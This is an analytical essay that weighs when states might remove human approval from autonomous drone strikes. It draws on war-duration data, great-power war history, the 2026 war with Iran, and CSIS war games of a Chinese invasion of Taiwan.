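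Harper's timetable shows how damaging the wait could be. If the state needed only new software and retrained units, and that took 90 days, it would make the change in the middle of the phase he considers most dangerous for the US coalition, when ships, aircraft and precision weapons would all be scarce. If it needed large numbers of new drones, it might have to wait for factories to expand, around six months into the war, so the "early losses" could last half a year. The enemy would use the same lull to improve its own machines.

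The inference fails if the early losses include Taiwan itself. In Harper's third case, outside suppliers abandon the coalition once China holds the island, and the war is over before an improvement that arrives on day 90 can affect it.

Where the inference holds, the pressure to delegate comes mostly in wartime, and it could be severe. Harper expects that once precision weapons run short, troops will have to fight at closer range and will take heavier casualties. Conscripts would take about a year to arrive. Commanders short of people would have a reason to let one operator supervise fifty drones, or to let the drones operate unsupervised. Jamming would add to the pressure. Hammes and Montgomery report that both Russia and Ukraine are developing autonomous weapons that can work without satellite navigation.

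A government would also have to weigh its spending before the war. In *American Defense Planning in the Shadow of Protracted War*, Montgomery and Ouellet (2024) warn that the high cost of seeking a quick victory could handicap the United States in a long war. By extension, rushing autonomous weapons into service for the first week of a war could be a mistake if it took money from the factories that would have to replace them. This trade-off is smaller for cheap drones that the same factories could keep making.

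The risk of nuclear war gives governments a reason to keep some decisions in human hands even after years of fighting. The war would stay conventional only while both sides avoided certain targets, and those limits may be unwritten and may change. An autonomous drone that mistook a nuclear missile launcher for a conventional one could cross one of those limits in a single attack. Commanders would therefore have a much stronger case for delegating strikes on landing craft in the strait than for delegating strikes on the Chinese mainland. Whether they kept to this distinction would depend partly on how badly the war was going.

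## The view that peacetime preparation decides either kind of war

Country A, in the earlier example, needed 90 days to field autonomous drones, which is too slow for a three-week war but fast enough for an 18-month one. That time also depends on what it did in peacetime. With good software, test ranges, trained units and factories, it might need ten days. Without them it might need two years, and even a long war could end before it caught up.

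Some analysts therefore refuse to choose between preparing for a short war and a long one. In a book from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Eyck Freymann and Harry Halem describe a "false choice" between getting the United States ready to fight in the next few years and rebuilding its forces around AI and autonomous systems. They argue that a force built only for today's threats will soon be obsolete, but that deterrence will collapse if the United States is unprepared to fight in the late 2020s.

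### Why wartime learning depends on peacetime

Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, argues in SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025) that armed forces learn in war largely through habits they formed in peace. He draws on Trent Hone's history of the US Navy, which spent decades before 1941 developing methods for turning experience into new tactics. After Pearl Harbor, its commanders used those methods to revise their plans and force structures based on their first battles, and they came to learn faster than the Japanese. Ryan concludes that "a walking start" is better than a standing one. However, the Navy had most of 1942 to learn, while Taiwan might have less than a month.

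This kind of learning takes more than good technology. *The Quick and the Dead* (Clark, Crone and Patt, 2026), a Hudson Institute report, compares AI to the railroad. By the late 19th century every major power had railroads and telegraph lines, but only Prussia built the organizations to use them well in war, so its armies could concentrate before their opponents reacted. AI, cloud computing and digital manufacturing are now just as widely available. Clark and his colleagues expect the advantage to go to the military that first builds "digital rails," meaning pipelines that carry combat data to engineers, simulations that test proposed changes, and secure channels that deliver those changes to units within hours. They write that in the US military today, classification reviews add weeks to that process, moving money adds months, and formal approvals add years.

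The United States adapted slowly in Iraq. Insurgents began blowing up its Humvees with roadside bombs in late 2003, and according to *The Illusion of Readiness* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, the mine-resistant vehicles that the Pentagon rushed to develop still took 20 months to produce. Barno and Bensahel (2020), in *Falling into the Adaptation Gap*, put much of the blame on the services. Soldiers and marines quickly improvised armor in their maintenance shops, but the Army and the Marine Corps resisted buying the new vehicles for several years, until Defense Secretary Robert Gates intervened. A change that took 20 months would come too late for an 18-month war.

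Software can be slow too. In *Compiling Advantage*, Lord and Patt describe software upgrades for the F-35 fighter that take years to plan, test and deliver, whereas a radio in Ukraine has a life cycle of about three months. Gary Roughead, a retired admiral who led the US Navy, writes in RealClearWorld's *Speed Not Scale Will Decide the Next War* (2026) that the design of most munitions is effectively fixed when they leave the factory, and that a meaningful upgrade typically takes years. He wants weapons with replaceable parts and software, and small factories near the fighting. His essay also promotes a particular procurement platform, which is a reason for some skepticism about his confidence that such a system would work. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, also identifies industry as the weak point, citing the inability of American and allied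 factories to field and sustain new weapons at scale rather than a lack of invention.

Ukraine is a problem for the strong version of this argument. Ryan writes that it built an advanced defense industry from "minimal foundations in 2021," and that Russia too has become faster at learning since invading. Israel's military quickly cleared AI tools for use after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Wartime urgency can evidently make up for much peacetime neglect, although Ukraine did not start from nothing. Its main battlefield software began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. Peacetime preparation probably matters most in the first months, after which the fighting forces any military that survives to build what it lacks.

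### How early losses carry into a long war

The two kinds of war are also connected, because a country has to fight a long war with whatever survives the opening. Montgomery and Ouellet call surviving the initial fight the first principle of a protracted war. If the United States sent its most valuable ships and aircraft to destroy an invasion fleet, it might lose many of them. Even if China then failed to take Taiwan, the United States would be poorly placed to break the stalemate that followed. Montgomery and Ouellet would rather look for cheap ways to keep Chinese forces off the island, and would even consider holding most American forces out of the opening until Washington chose to use them. American planners made a similar change between the world wars, when they gave up plans to rush to defend US possessions in the Western Pacific and prepared to wear Japan down gradually.

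An essay from the Hoover Institution sets the goal of denying Beijing victory "in the opening weeks or over the course of a prolonged war." US forces would need enough strength left after the first missile and cyberattacks to prevent a quick Chinese win. Alliances, access to bases and industrial cooperation would have to be in place before the war began.

Those aims can conflict. Freymann and Halem insist that the United States build now whatever it needs to win the opening phase, while Montgomery and Ouellet might hold back some of the forces that could win it. If Taiwan fell in the meantime, the preserved fleet would face the much harder task of retaking it. Cheap weapons make the two aims easier to reconcile, because a country can use up thousands of drones in the first week without weakening itself for the second year. The Foreign Affairs essay recommends a mix of a few expensive platforms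 and many cheap, expendable ones.

How much the opening of a war affects the rest of it depends on how fast a country can replace its losses. Suppose that requiring operator approval causes Country A to lose 60 of its 100 drone teams in the first month, when autonomous drones would have limited the loss to 40. If it can train ten teams a month, the rule has set it back two months. If the rule causes it to lose an aircraft carrier, which takes about ten years to build, the loss will last for the whole war. So the carry-over argument for delegation is much stronger for defending a carrier against missiles than for attacking trucks with cheap drones.

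### Preparing to delegate without delegating

None of this requires a state to remove human approval in peacetime. Clark and his colleagues say the advantage they describe comes from changing software, tactics and equipment across the whole force between engagements, not from faster decisions within one. If an operator takes 40 seconds to approve a strike, engineers can still send out better jamming resistance the next day.

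A drone's autonomous mode can stay switched off until a war begins, and ships already carry a weapon that works somewhat like this. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that can run by algorithm. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes how an operator can switch on the automatic mode when too many missiles are approaching to handle otherwise, so a person decides when to use the machine's speed.

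A military can also collect combat data while people make the decisions. In *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions* (Lowy Institute, 2026), Ryan describes a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 human drone crews on the front line. The system has collected two million hours of footage since 2022, which developers use to train AI models. In March 2026 Ukraine opened the system to several AI companies at once.

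The same approach could test a machine's judgment before anyone relied on it. Suppose a drone's software marks 1,000 vehicles as missile launchers and operators reject 80 of them. Engineers can study those 80 cases, and later footage may show how often the operators were wrong. The method doesn't cover drones that lose their link, because they send back no picture for an operator to judge, and the military most wants autonomy in those cases.

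Test ranges can fill part of that gap. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), urge the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine and "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." They want the experiments done during training and exercises, in settings the United States controls, with careful study of where the systems fail. They are arguing for rehearsal, although they expect people to move gradually out of the loop. Their evidence for Russia's lead is mixed. They describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, but write in the same paper that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

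Rehearsal of autonomous operations is already under way. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* reports that in February 2026 Collins Aerospace software completed a four-hour semi-autonomous flight test for a US program to build uncrewed combat aircraft. It also cautions that a person supervising several such machines at once may not exercise real judgment, and that good oversight depends on training and on how commanders divide the work. Units therefore have to practice human control too. A military that rehearsed only the autonomous mode might find in wartime that its operators no longer knew how to supervise it.

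If Country A's drones already had a tested autonomous mode and its units had practiced with it, its time to adapt might fall from 90 days to five, most of them spent deciding to make the change and getting the order through. In the 21-day war, Country A would then fight the last 16 days on equal terms. Whether it could survive the first five would depend on how much damage the enemy's faster drones did in that time.

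### What preparation cannot supply

The main objection is that armed forces learn the most important things only by fighting. In an interview summarized in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), Bryan Clark says that meaningful adaptation requires contact with a thinking opponent. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, similarly argues that battlefield limits led Russia to make better choices about AI than Western militaries made amid abundance.

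Peacetime exercises are a weak substitute for combat. Barno and Bensahel complain that predictable scenarios and artificial limits discourage soldiers from thinking freely. The Foreign Affairs essay suggests running exercises for longer than the usual two weeks and requiring the troops who play the enemy to try unexpected tactics. These changes could improve exercises, but those troops would still be guessing at what the PLA would do. Equipment that passed its tests also goes out of date. Ryan recounts a warning from Ukraine's ambassador to Australia that Russian jamming and other countermeasures had made technology from three years earlier obsolete, and that allied countries did not know this because they had not tested their own systems against those countermeasures.

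Trust is even harder to build on a range. A commander who has never let a machine choose a target may leave the autonomous mode off when the radio links fail, or turn it on in a crowded town where it should stay off. Watching someone else's war may not change such habits. Ryan writes that Ukraine was using cheap interceptor drones on a large scale by late 2024, but the first reported Pentagon inquiry about buying them came in March 2026. He blames unwillingness to act, since the information was available throughout.

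This objection is good, but it supports limited delegation at most. Clark counts "gray zone" encounters, meaning hostile moves short of war, as contact with a thinking opponent. The United States can learn about Chinese reactions to pressure from these encounters without letting a machine fire at anyone. Navies can also let automatic guns shoot at incoming missiles, which gives crews experience of trusting a machine. That experience does not carry over well to land, because a missile diving at a ship is far easier to identify than a launcher parked among fuel trucks.

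A government that believed these lessons could be learned only in combat might want to hand control to AI in smaller wars. The United States, which fought Iran in 2026, could use a similar conflict to test autonomous targeting that it did not need there, to prepare for a war with China. Nearby civilians would bear much of the risk. Bondar and Mande's proposal avoids this by keeping the experiments on American training grounds, though the lessons would be less realistic.

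Preparation has dangers of its own. A rival may be able to photograph a new drone but cannot see whether its software requires human approval. If an American drone had an autonomous mode that was not in use, China might therefore respond as if the United States had already handed control to the software. The fast update channels that Clark and his colleagues want would also make it easy to expand the set of targets a drone may attack, perhaps without a senior official noticing. Clark and his colleagues would send out only changes that had passed validation, and Roughead wants safety certification to keep pace with new versions. But a simulation cannot include an enemy trick that nobody has seen yet, and a commander who is losing will be tempted to shorten the tests.

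On this view, the decisive peacetime choices are those a state cannot hurry once fighting starts. It cannot train engineers, open factories, win basing rights or properly test an autonomous mode in a few weeks. A prepared state can still change its rule on human approval during the war, so it need not settle that rule in peacetime. The exception is an attack that would be over before anyone could order the change, such as a missile salvo aimed at a ship. Refusing to build and test an autonomous mode would not necessarily keep people in control for longer, because a state that began to lose might have to choose between defeat and untested software.

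## How long wars between strong states have lasted

Country A might need ten days, 90 days or two years to field autonomous drones, depending on how well it had prepared. Whether that would be soon enough depends on how long the war lasts. Records of when wars between states began and ended go back to 1816, so there is plenty of evidence about wars in general, but much less about wars between states as strong as the United States and China.

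### Wars of all kinds

Correlates of War, an academic data project, counts a conflict between states as a war if it kills at least 1,000 of their troops in battle. In *Durations of wars* (2026), a blogger who claims no expertise in military history used its records to measure wars that began between 1823 and 2003, from the day the first state joined the fighting to the day the last one left. The median war lasted 139 days. The mean was 408 days because a few wars went on for years. Honduras and El Salvador fought for four days in 1969, while the second phase of the Vietnam War lasted 3,734 days.

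By the blogger's figures, about a third of the wars had ended by day 74 and about two-fifths by day 95. Country A, with its 90 days, would have been too late for nearly 40 percent of them. People who worry about a short war therefore have a reasonable case, at least if a war over Taiwan would resemble the average war.

Among wars that reached day 74, the median total length was 261 days, so half of them still had more than six months to run. One in ten lasted longer than 1,752 days, or nearly five years. The expected length is greater for these wars than for all wars because quick victories and ceasefires have dropped out of the sample. A government still fighting on day 74 could begin a 90-day program then and finish it on day 164, when more than half of these wars were still going on. The blogger also found no tendency for wars to become shorter or longer over the two centuries.

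Wars look longer in CSIS's *How Does It End?*, which Benjamin Jensen wrote in 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. It uses Uppsala Conflict Data Program records of interstate wars since 1946. Of these wars, 26 percent ended in less than 30 days, lasting eight days on average, and another 25 percent ended within a year. Those that passed a year went on for more than a decade on average, with sporadic clashes. Negotiated ends became less likely with time. Among wars that ended within a month, 44 percent stopped with a ceasefire or peace agreement, while 24 percent of those lasting between a month and a year ended in a ceasefire.

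The counting method probably explains much of the difference. Uppsala's usual threshold for an armed conflict is 25 battle deaths a year, so a border dispute with occasional shooting can count as one conflict that lasts a decade. Such a conflict gives both armies plenty of time to change their weapons, but it has little in common with a fight for Taiwan. Jensen's figure for the first month is more useful here. A quarter of the wars ended within that month, when Country A would have been less than a third of the way through its 90 days.

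Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, used hazard analysis to study why some wars last longer than others. This method estimates the chance that an ongoing war will end in the next interval, and how that chance changes with factors such as terrain, strategy and each side's military strength. Such factors mattered more than the states' type of government. Strategic surprise had little effect, on average, on how long wars lasted.

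That weakens the case for a plan to end a war over Taiwan quickly with a surprise attack. Surprise may still affect who wins, though, and it may have shortened some wars even if it did not do so on average over 170 years. Bennett and Stam later corrected errors in the accuracy they had reported for their model, in *Revisiting predictions of war duration*. The model still predicted the length of wars better than a naive guess.

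### Wars between great powers

The closest comparisons for a war between the United States and China are wars with a great power on each side. Hammes and Montgomery list six long ones since 1750, which lasted from three to 23 years, and five short ones. One of the long wars, the US Civil War, was not between states. They don't mention three others: the Crimean War, the 1859 war between France and Austria, and the 1939 fighting between Soviet and Japanese armies at Nomonhan, on the Mongolian border. Leaving out the Civil War and adding these three gives thirteen wars.

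| War | Main opponents | Fighting | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austro-Prussian War | Prussia, Austria | June–July 1866 | 6 weeks |
| Franco-Austrian War | France, Austria | April–July 1859 | 11 weeks |
| Spanish-American War | United States, Spain | April–August 1898 | 4 months |
| Nomonhan | Soviet Union, Japan | May–September 1939 | 4 months |
| Franco-Prussian War | Prussia, France | July 1870–January 1871 | 6 months |
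| Sino-Japanese War | Japan, China | July 1894–April 1895 | 9 months |
| Russo-Japanese War | Japan, Russia | February 1904–September 1905 | 19 months |
| Crimean War | Britain and France, Russia | October 1853–March 1856 | 2½ years |
| Korean War | United States, China | June 1950–July 1953 | 3 years |
| First World War | Germany, the Allies | July 1914–November 1918 | 4 years |
| Second World War | Germany and Japan, the Allies | September 1939–September 1945 | 6 years |
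| Seven Years' War | Britain and Prussia, France and Austria | 1756–1763 | 7 years |
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars | France, shifting coalitions | 1792–1815 | 23 years, with pauses |

Of the thirteen wars, the median was the Russo-Japanese War, which lasted 19 months, about four times the median for interstate wars in general. None ended within a month, and only two ended within 90 days. Going by these wars alone, Country A would probably have time to adapt.

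Hammes and Montgomery think the short wars were a special case, because in each of them a rising power was "smashing a collapsing one." They don't think the United States and China fit that pattern, so they expect a war between them to last years. Their explanation fits Japan's victory over imperial China and the American victory over Spain, but it fits the other short wars less well. Austria remained a great power for half a century after 1866, and many Europeans expected France to win in 1870. If historians call a state "collapsing" because it lost quickly, no short war could count as evidence against the explanation.

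The two short wars missing from the list don't fit its pattern either. In 1859 Napoleon III beat Austria in two large battles and then chose to settle. In 1939 the Soviet Union routed a Japanese force in a dispute over a strip of steppe, and both governments stopped there. Neither loser was collapsing. The stakes in both wars were limited, so the governments could quit. Beijing is unlikely to see Taiwan as a limited stake, though Washington might.

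A country can also be defeated within weeks in a war that lasts for years. Germany defeated France in about six weeks in 1940, and the Allies did not land in Normandy until four years later. A French program that needed 90 days would have come too late, even though the war lasted six years. Taiwan could be in the same position. The long wars in the table are therefore more reassuring for Washington than for Taipei, because the United States, like Britain in 1940, could lose the opening battle and still be able to fight.

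Governments have often expected short wars and got long ones. Curlee cites the historian Cathal Nolan, who surveyed six centuries of great-power conflict and named this mistake the "short-war illusion," the hope that one decisive blow will spare an aggressor a war of attrition it would probably lose. Nolan finds that the idea appeals most to the powers that would suffer most if it proved wrong. Germany entered both world wars hoping for a quick victory because it feared a long war on two fronts. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in the hope that Washington would negotiate. Hammes and Montgomery add that national leaders at the time assumed each of their long wars would be short.

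This is good evidence that leaders are poor at forecasting the length of wars. It's weaker evidence that quick victories are rare, because successful bets on a short war, such as Prussia's in 1866, aren't called illusions. The forecasting problem matters for military AI because a government that drops human approval in peacetime, expecting a three-week war, is relying on a kind of prediction that has a bad record.

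The record of great-power wars also has serious limits. Thirteen wars are too few for a precise estimate, and another historian might leave out Spain or China and get a higher median. The list also leaves out any crises in which leaders backed down because they foresaw a long, ruinous war. The wars on the list may therefore come disproportionately from cases in which at least one side expected to win quickly, and it is hard to know how that affects their length.

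The largest gap in this record is the lack of a great-power war with nuclear weapons on both sides. Only the Korean War came after 1945, and China had no nuclear weapons then. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) describes the arrival of nuclear weapons as coinciding with peace among the major powers. The nearest case is the Kargil War of 1999, when India and Pakistan, both with nuclear weapons, fought for about ten weeks in the mountains of Kashmir. India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line that divides the region. This is a single small war, and it was shorter than the time Country A's drones would take to arrive.

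### Four wars since 2022

Recent wars have been both short and long. In CSIS's *How to Think About Modern Warfare* (2025), the historian Eliot Cohen contrasts short conventional wars of the Cold War, such as the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and the China-Vietnam war of 1979, with the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East, which has lasted for years. Cohen thinks war has changed, but two conflicts between states in 2025 ended in under two weeks.

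Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the clearest recent case of a plan for a short war that failed. Russia tried to kill President Volodymyr Zelensky and seize Kyiv within days, and Curlee writes that the attempt failed just as quickly. The war entered its 1,461st day on February 24, 2026, according to Russia Matters' *Why an Unjust Peace Is Better Than More War in Ukraine* (2026). It has lasted longer than roughly 90 percent of the wars in the Correlates of War figures. Both armies have had time to change their weapons many times. Time to adapt has kept Ukraine in the war, but after four years Russia still held most of the southern corridor to Crimea that it had seized in the opening weeks.

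The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was far shorter. Gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April. India struck targets in Pakistan on May 7, the two countries attacked each other with missiles and drones, and they agreed to a ceasefire on May 10. Neither tried to take territory. The deaths were far below 1,000, so Correlates of War would not count it as a war. Its figures therefore leave out some of the shortest fights between well-armed states, so they may understate how often fighting ends quickly. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said afterward that his country had only paused its operation.

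The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 lasted twelve days. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites, the United States bombed nuclear facilities, and a ceasefire took effect on June 24. On February 28, 2026, 249 days after the ceasefire, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, and that war has not ended. Before the second attack, analysts could easily have taken the June war as proof that modern wars end fast. A dataset could now record a twelve-day war followed by a long one, or a single conflict that had lasted about 540 days by early December 2026.

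Wars between states often restart. Fighting resumed after 18 of the 72 times that interstate wars stopped between 1946 and 2023. *How Wars End*, Sweijs and Bertolini's analysis for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, finds that only a fifth of wars since the Second World War had a decisive outcome. Four in ten peace agreements negotiated between 1975 and 2018 broke down.

A pause between rounds of fighting partly weakens the case for handing control to AI in peacetime. If Country A did badly in a twelve-day war because its operators had to approve every strike, a 249-day pause would give it more than twice the time it needs to field autonomous drones. But the pause would help only if Country A still held what the next round was about. Iran kept its territory and government after its twelve-day war, while Taiwan might lose both in a successful invasion.

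### The war with Iran

In February 2026 the United States and Israel opened a war against Iran with the kind of attack that advocates of a quick war recommend. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the senior military command. Curlee describes the war as planned to last three weeks, but by December 5 it had been going on for 280 days.

Iran kept fighting after the strikes on its leadership. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, fired missiles and drones at Israel and US bases within hours. Within days the clerical bodies that choose the supreme leader had appointed Khamenei's son to the post. By American measures the air campaign went well. Curlee writes that the United States won control of the air, sank most of Iran's larger warships and killed the commander who was running the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

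The strait stayed shut anyway. About a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas passes through it, and Iran made it too dangerous for commercial ships with drones, antiship missiles, fast boats and mines laid from fishing vessels. An Iranian mine can cost as little as $1,500. Clearing mines is slow. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies took 51 days to sweep about 900 of them, even with Iraqi maps. In 2026 Iran provided no maps and claimed it couldn't find all the mines it had laid. An American effort to escort ships offered little more than advice on routes, and the United States paused it within days.

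The fighting then stopped and restarted several times. A ceasefire began on April 8, after 39 days. Talks in Pakistan failed a few days later, and the United States imposed its own blockade on Iranian ports. *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reported that in mid-June officials from both countries announced a preliminary deal, which left Iran's nuclear program for later talks. The two governments signed the memorandum about 110 days into the war. According to Curlee, it lifted US sanctions, released frozen Iranian money and committed Washington and its partners to help pay for reconstruction. Ships could use the strait for free for 60 days, after which Iran would charge them.

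The deal lasted about three weeks. On July 8 a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery*, warned that the ceasefire was close to collapse, and it collapsed that day after new attacks on shipping. Another truce followed in August. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts since February and said neither had brought more than a temporary pause. Later that month, Nakhoul's *After six months, the Iran war has reached its endgame* (2026) called the result "a costly stalemate" and said Iran's government was under economic siege but still in power and convinced that time was on its side. In the autumn Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen launched missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia.

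The August 17 deadline for a final agreement passed without one. By November the talks had frozen, according to Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported on December 5 that Iran's foreign minister was still offering to negotiate on the basis of the June memorandum. The same day, the Guard Corps's naval commander said the strait remained closed and vowed to break the American blockade. He put traffic at five or six ships a day, compared with more than 3,600 a month (about 120 a day) before the war. Xinhua, China's state news agency, was relaying Iranian officials, who have reason to exaggerate their control of the strait.

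How long the war with Iran has lasted depends on what counts as its end. If it ended at the April ceasefire, it lasted 39 days, which is barely protracted by Harper's threshold of 30 to 45 days. The *Durations of wars* post, written on day 74 during that ceasefire, treated the war as ongoing because a blockade is an act of war. It gave a median total length of 261 days for wars that had reached day 74, and the war with Iran passed 261 days on November 16.

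The first weeks were decisive in the air, where the United States and Israel quickly won control and have kept it, but not at sea, where control of the strait is still unsettled. If Country A had been fighting this war, its autonomous drones would have reached its units on day 90, during the long ceasefire and well before the fighting resumed in July. That would have been too late for the opening air battle but in time for the contest at sea.

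### How far the Iran war resembles a war over Taiwan

Two findings seem likely to hold for an island. A state can survive the death of its leader if it has arranged for a successor, and cheap weapons can close a narrow stretch of water to merchant ships from a country with a much stronger navy. The Taiwan Strait is narrow enough for both sides to use such weapons. Taiwan could use mines, drones and mobile missile launchers against an invasion fleet, and China could use them to keep supply ships away from Taiwan.

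Most other features of the Iran war would transfer poorly to a war over Taiwan. The United States and Israel attacked Iran mainly from the air and never tried to take the country, so the war could not end in the way that matters most for Taiwan, with one side holding the ground. Iran is vast and has land borders with seven countries, so it could scatter its launchers and still receive goods overland, while Taiwan is an island barely larger than Maryland. Iran was also fighting for survival against a United States that had chosen to fight. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would again be the distant power that could leave, but China would be fighting close to home for something its leaders call essential. Roy (2026), in *How useful are the Ukraine and Iran wars to Taiwan's defence strategy?*, also doubts that Taiwan can easily copy what worked elsewhere, because local conditions differ.

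Earlier island wars may be better guides, although they involved weaker states. In July 1974, Turkey landed troops on Cyprus, about 40 miles from its coast. Within a month it held more than a third of the island, and its troops are still there. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in a single day in April 1982, and a British fleet sailed 8,000 miles and recaptured them about ten weeks later. Both campaigns ended in less than 90 days. The Falklands war shows that a distant power can retake a seized island, but Argentina had no missile force comparable to China's, and its coast was some 300 miles from the islands.

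A blockade of Taiwan would look more like the war with Iran. Curlee notes that it would give Washington much more time to bring in forces than an invasion would. It would also give all sides time to change their weapons, including how much they left to machines. But Taiwan imports about 97 percent of its energy and keeps only a few days' supply of liquefied natural gas, so it might run short of electricity long before a 90-day program ended.

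## What war games and weapon stocks show about the first weeks over Taiwan

No past war closely resembles a Chinese landing on Taiwan, so the best public estimates of how long the fight for the island would last come from analysts' war games. Missile stocks are almost as important a source of evidence, because neither side could replace its best missiles before the fight ended.

### How a war game produces a result

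The most detailed public games come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 games of a Chinese invasion in 2026. One team commanded China's forces and another those of the United States and its partners. Players gave orders to squadrons of aircraft, groups of warships and troops ashore, and the organizers used fixed rules to work out the losses. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games covered about three weeks of war.

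The rules combined history with data on weapons. Cancian and colleagues estimated how fast China could unload troops by studying the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands. For ships under attack, they used published figures on missile defenses. Ships fired two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor had a 70 percent chance of stopping it, so both would fail 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Ships had further chances to defend themselves, and on average 5.6 percent of subsonic cruise missiles hit.

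Ships in real wars have done worse. In a record of attacks since 1967, 27 percent of the missiles fired at alert, defended ships hit their targets. The organizers therefore ran some games with a hit rate of 25 percent. They credited the United States with about 450 LRASMs, long-range missiles built to sink ships. Raising the hit rate from 5.6 to 25 percent increases the hits from those missiles from about 25 to about 112, against a Chinese landing fleet of 96 large ships. The assumed hit rate can therefore make a big difference to how long the fleet survives.

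Secret data would not remove this kind of uncertainty. Before the US Air Force fielded one type of air-to-air missile in Vietnam, classified tests projected that 92 percent would hit, but only 13 percent did in combat. Game designers also disagree with one another. In a game that US war colleges use, an American F-35 fighter that attacks a Chinese J-20 has a 50 percent chance of destroying it. In most real air wars, air forces have lost an aircraft on fewer than one sortie in a hundred.

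Cancian and colleagues listed 25 assumptions that could go either way, such as whether Japan would let American aircraft fight from its bases. With two options for each, there are about 33.5 million combinations. They ran the most likely combination three times and used most of the other runs to test assumptions that favored China. Their games can show which assumptions matter, but 24 runs can't be used to estimate the odds that an invasion would succeed.

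### Why most of the landings failed

Chinese troops got ashore in every game. In the first hours, Chinese bombardment destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force. The PLA then crossed the strait and usually landed in the south of the island, where the defenses were lighter. But it could land only about 8,000 troops on the first day, compared with 90,000 Allied troops at Normandy, and its ships had to anchor off the beaches to unload. Taiwanese shore batteries and American aircraft and submarines sank them there.

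The table gives average results for each set of assumptions. The last row comes from a single game.

| Assumptions | Days of fighting | PLA troops ashore at the end | US aircraft lost | US ships lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 14 | 30,000 | 270 | 17 | Two clear Chinese defeats, one near-defeat |
| Favorable to the defenders | 7 | 22,000 | 200 | 8 | Chinese defeat |
| Favorable to China | 21 | 43,000 | 484 | 14 | Mostly stalemate |
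| Taiwan fights alone | 70 | 165,000 | None | None | China takes the island |

In the three games with the most likely assumptions, the defenders sank at least 90 percent of the landing fleet. Two ended within ten days, with the PLA short of supplies and unable to take a major city. In the third, Chinese troops captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept it closed, and by day 21 their position was hopeless. The result usually depended on whether China could capture a port or airfield and keep it working before running out of ships.

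Winning involved heavy losses, including two U.S. aircraft carriers in each of those three games. About nine in ten of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them.

China won outright when the United States stayed out, and PLA armor reached the presidential palace in Taipei after ten weeks. Cancian and colleagues then designed a scenario to find out what China would need to beat the United States as well. They assumed that Japan would refuse the use of its bases and that China could keep American bombers out of the fight. China won, and the United States lost four carriers and 43 cruisers and destroyers. Smaller changes also helped China, such as the United States entering two weeks late or Taiwan's army taking four days to react.

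Country A's 90-day program would have finished too late for every game that reached a clear result. Even when Taiwan fought alone and held out longest, it fell 20 days before the program would have ended. But the defenders won the most likely games without any such drones, relying on forces they already had, especially long-range anti-ship missiles and air bases in Japan. The program might have finished in time in the stalemates, some of which could have lasted many months.

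### What the games leave out

These results do not show whether delegation would change who wins. Cancian and colleagues gave each side only the capabilities that it had demonstrated or firmly planned to field, and no assumption on their scorecard concerns who approves a strike. Each turn also covers half a week, and a player gives a squadron one set of orders per turn, so the results would not reflect a 40-second wait for an operator's permission.

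The organizers also stopped most games once the outcome looked inevitable, although they acknowledge that a full campaign would generally take months. Calling a result inevitable in week three assumes that neither side will bring in anything new afterward, and people who expect a long war disagree with that assumption. A Chinese foothold that looked secure on day 21 might not survive the arrival of thousands of new drones on day 90.

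Taiwan could not surrender in these games. If it surrendered before American forces arrived, the organizers write, "the rest is futile." But the strikes on leaders and headquarters that Curlee expects are meant to bring about an early surrender. We can therefore learn little from the games about the quickest way China might win.

Other games use different rules. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick describe a game played for the House of Representatives' committee on China, in which the Chinese team had more than 30,000 troops on Taiwan after three days. The CSIS rules allowed about 16,000 after three and a half days. Nobody has tried such a landing with modern weapons, so it is unclear which figure is more realistic.

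Classified games reportedly go worse for the United States. Cancian and colleagues suspect that many of them cover only the first few days, before American reinforcements arrive, or overstate China's abilities. Goldstein (2025), in *Target Taiwan*, is more pessimistic than they are and thinks that even an American intervention might not save Taiwan.

### How fast the missiles run out

In every game with the most likely assumptions, the United States fired its entire stock of LRASMs within the first week. It also had the JASSM-ER, a similar missile built to hit targets on land. Cancian and colleagues gave the United States about 3,650 of these and assumed that they had some ability to hit ships. When they dropped that assumption, the fighting lasted longer and China did better. By the end of the games that stopped in stalemate, China had fired all its ground-launched conventional ballistic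 missiles and about two-thirds of its long-range cruise missiles.

The war with Iran has since shown how fast real stocks shrink. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, US forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and about 1,100 JASSMs in the 39 days of bombing before the April ceasefire. They may have used more than half of the prewar stock of four of the seven missile types studied.

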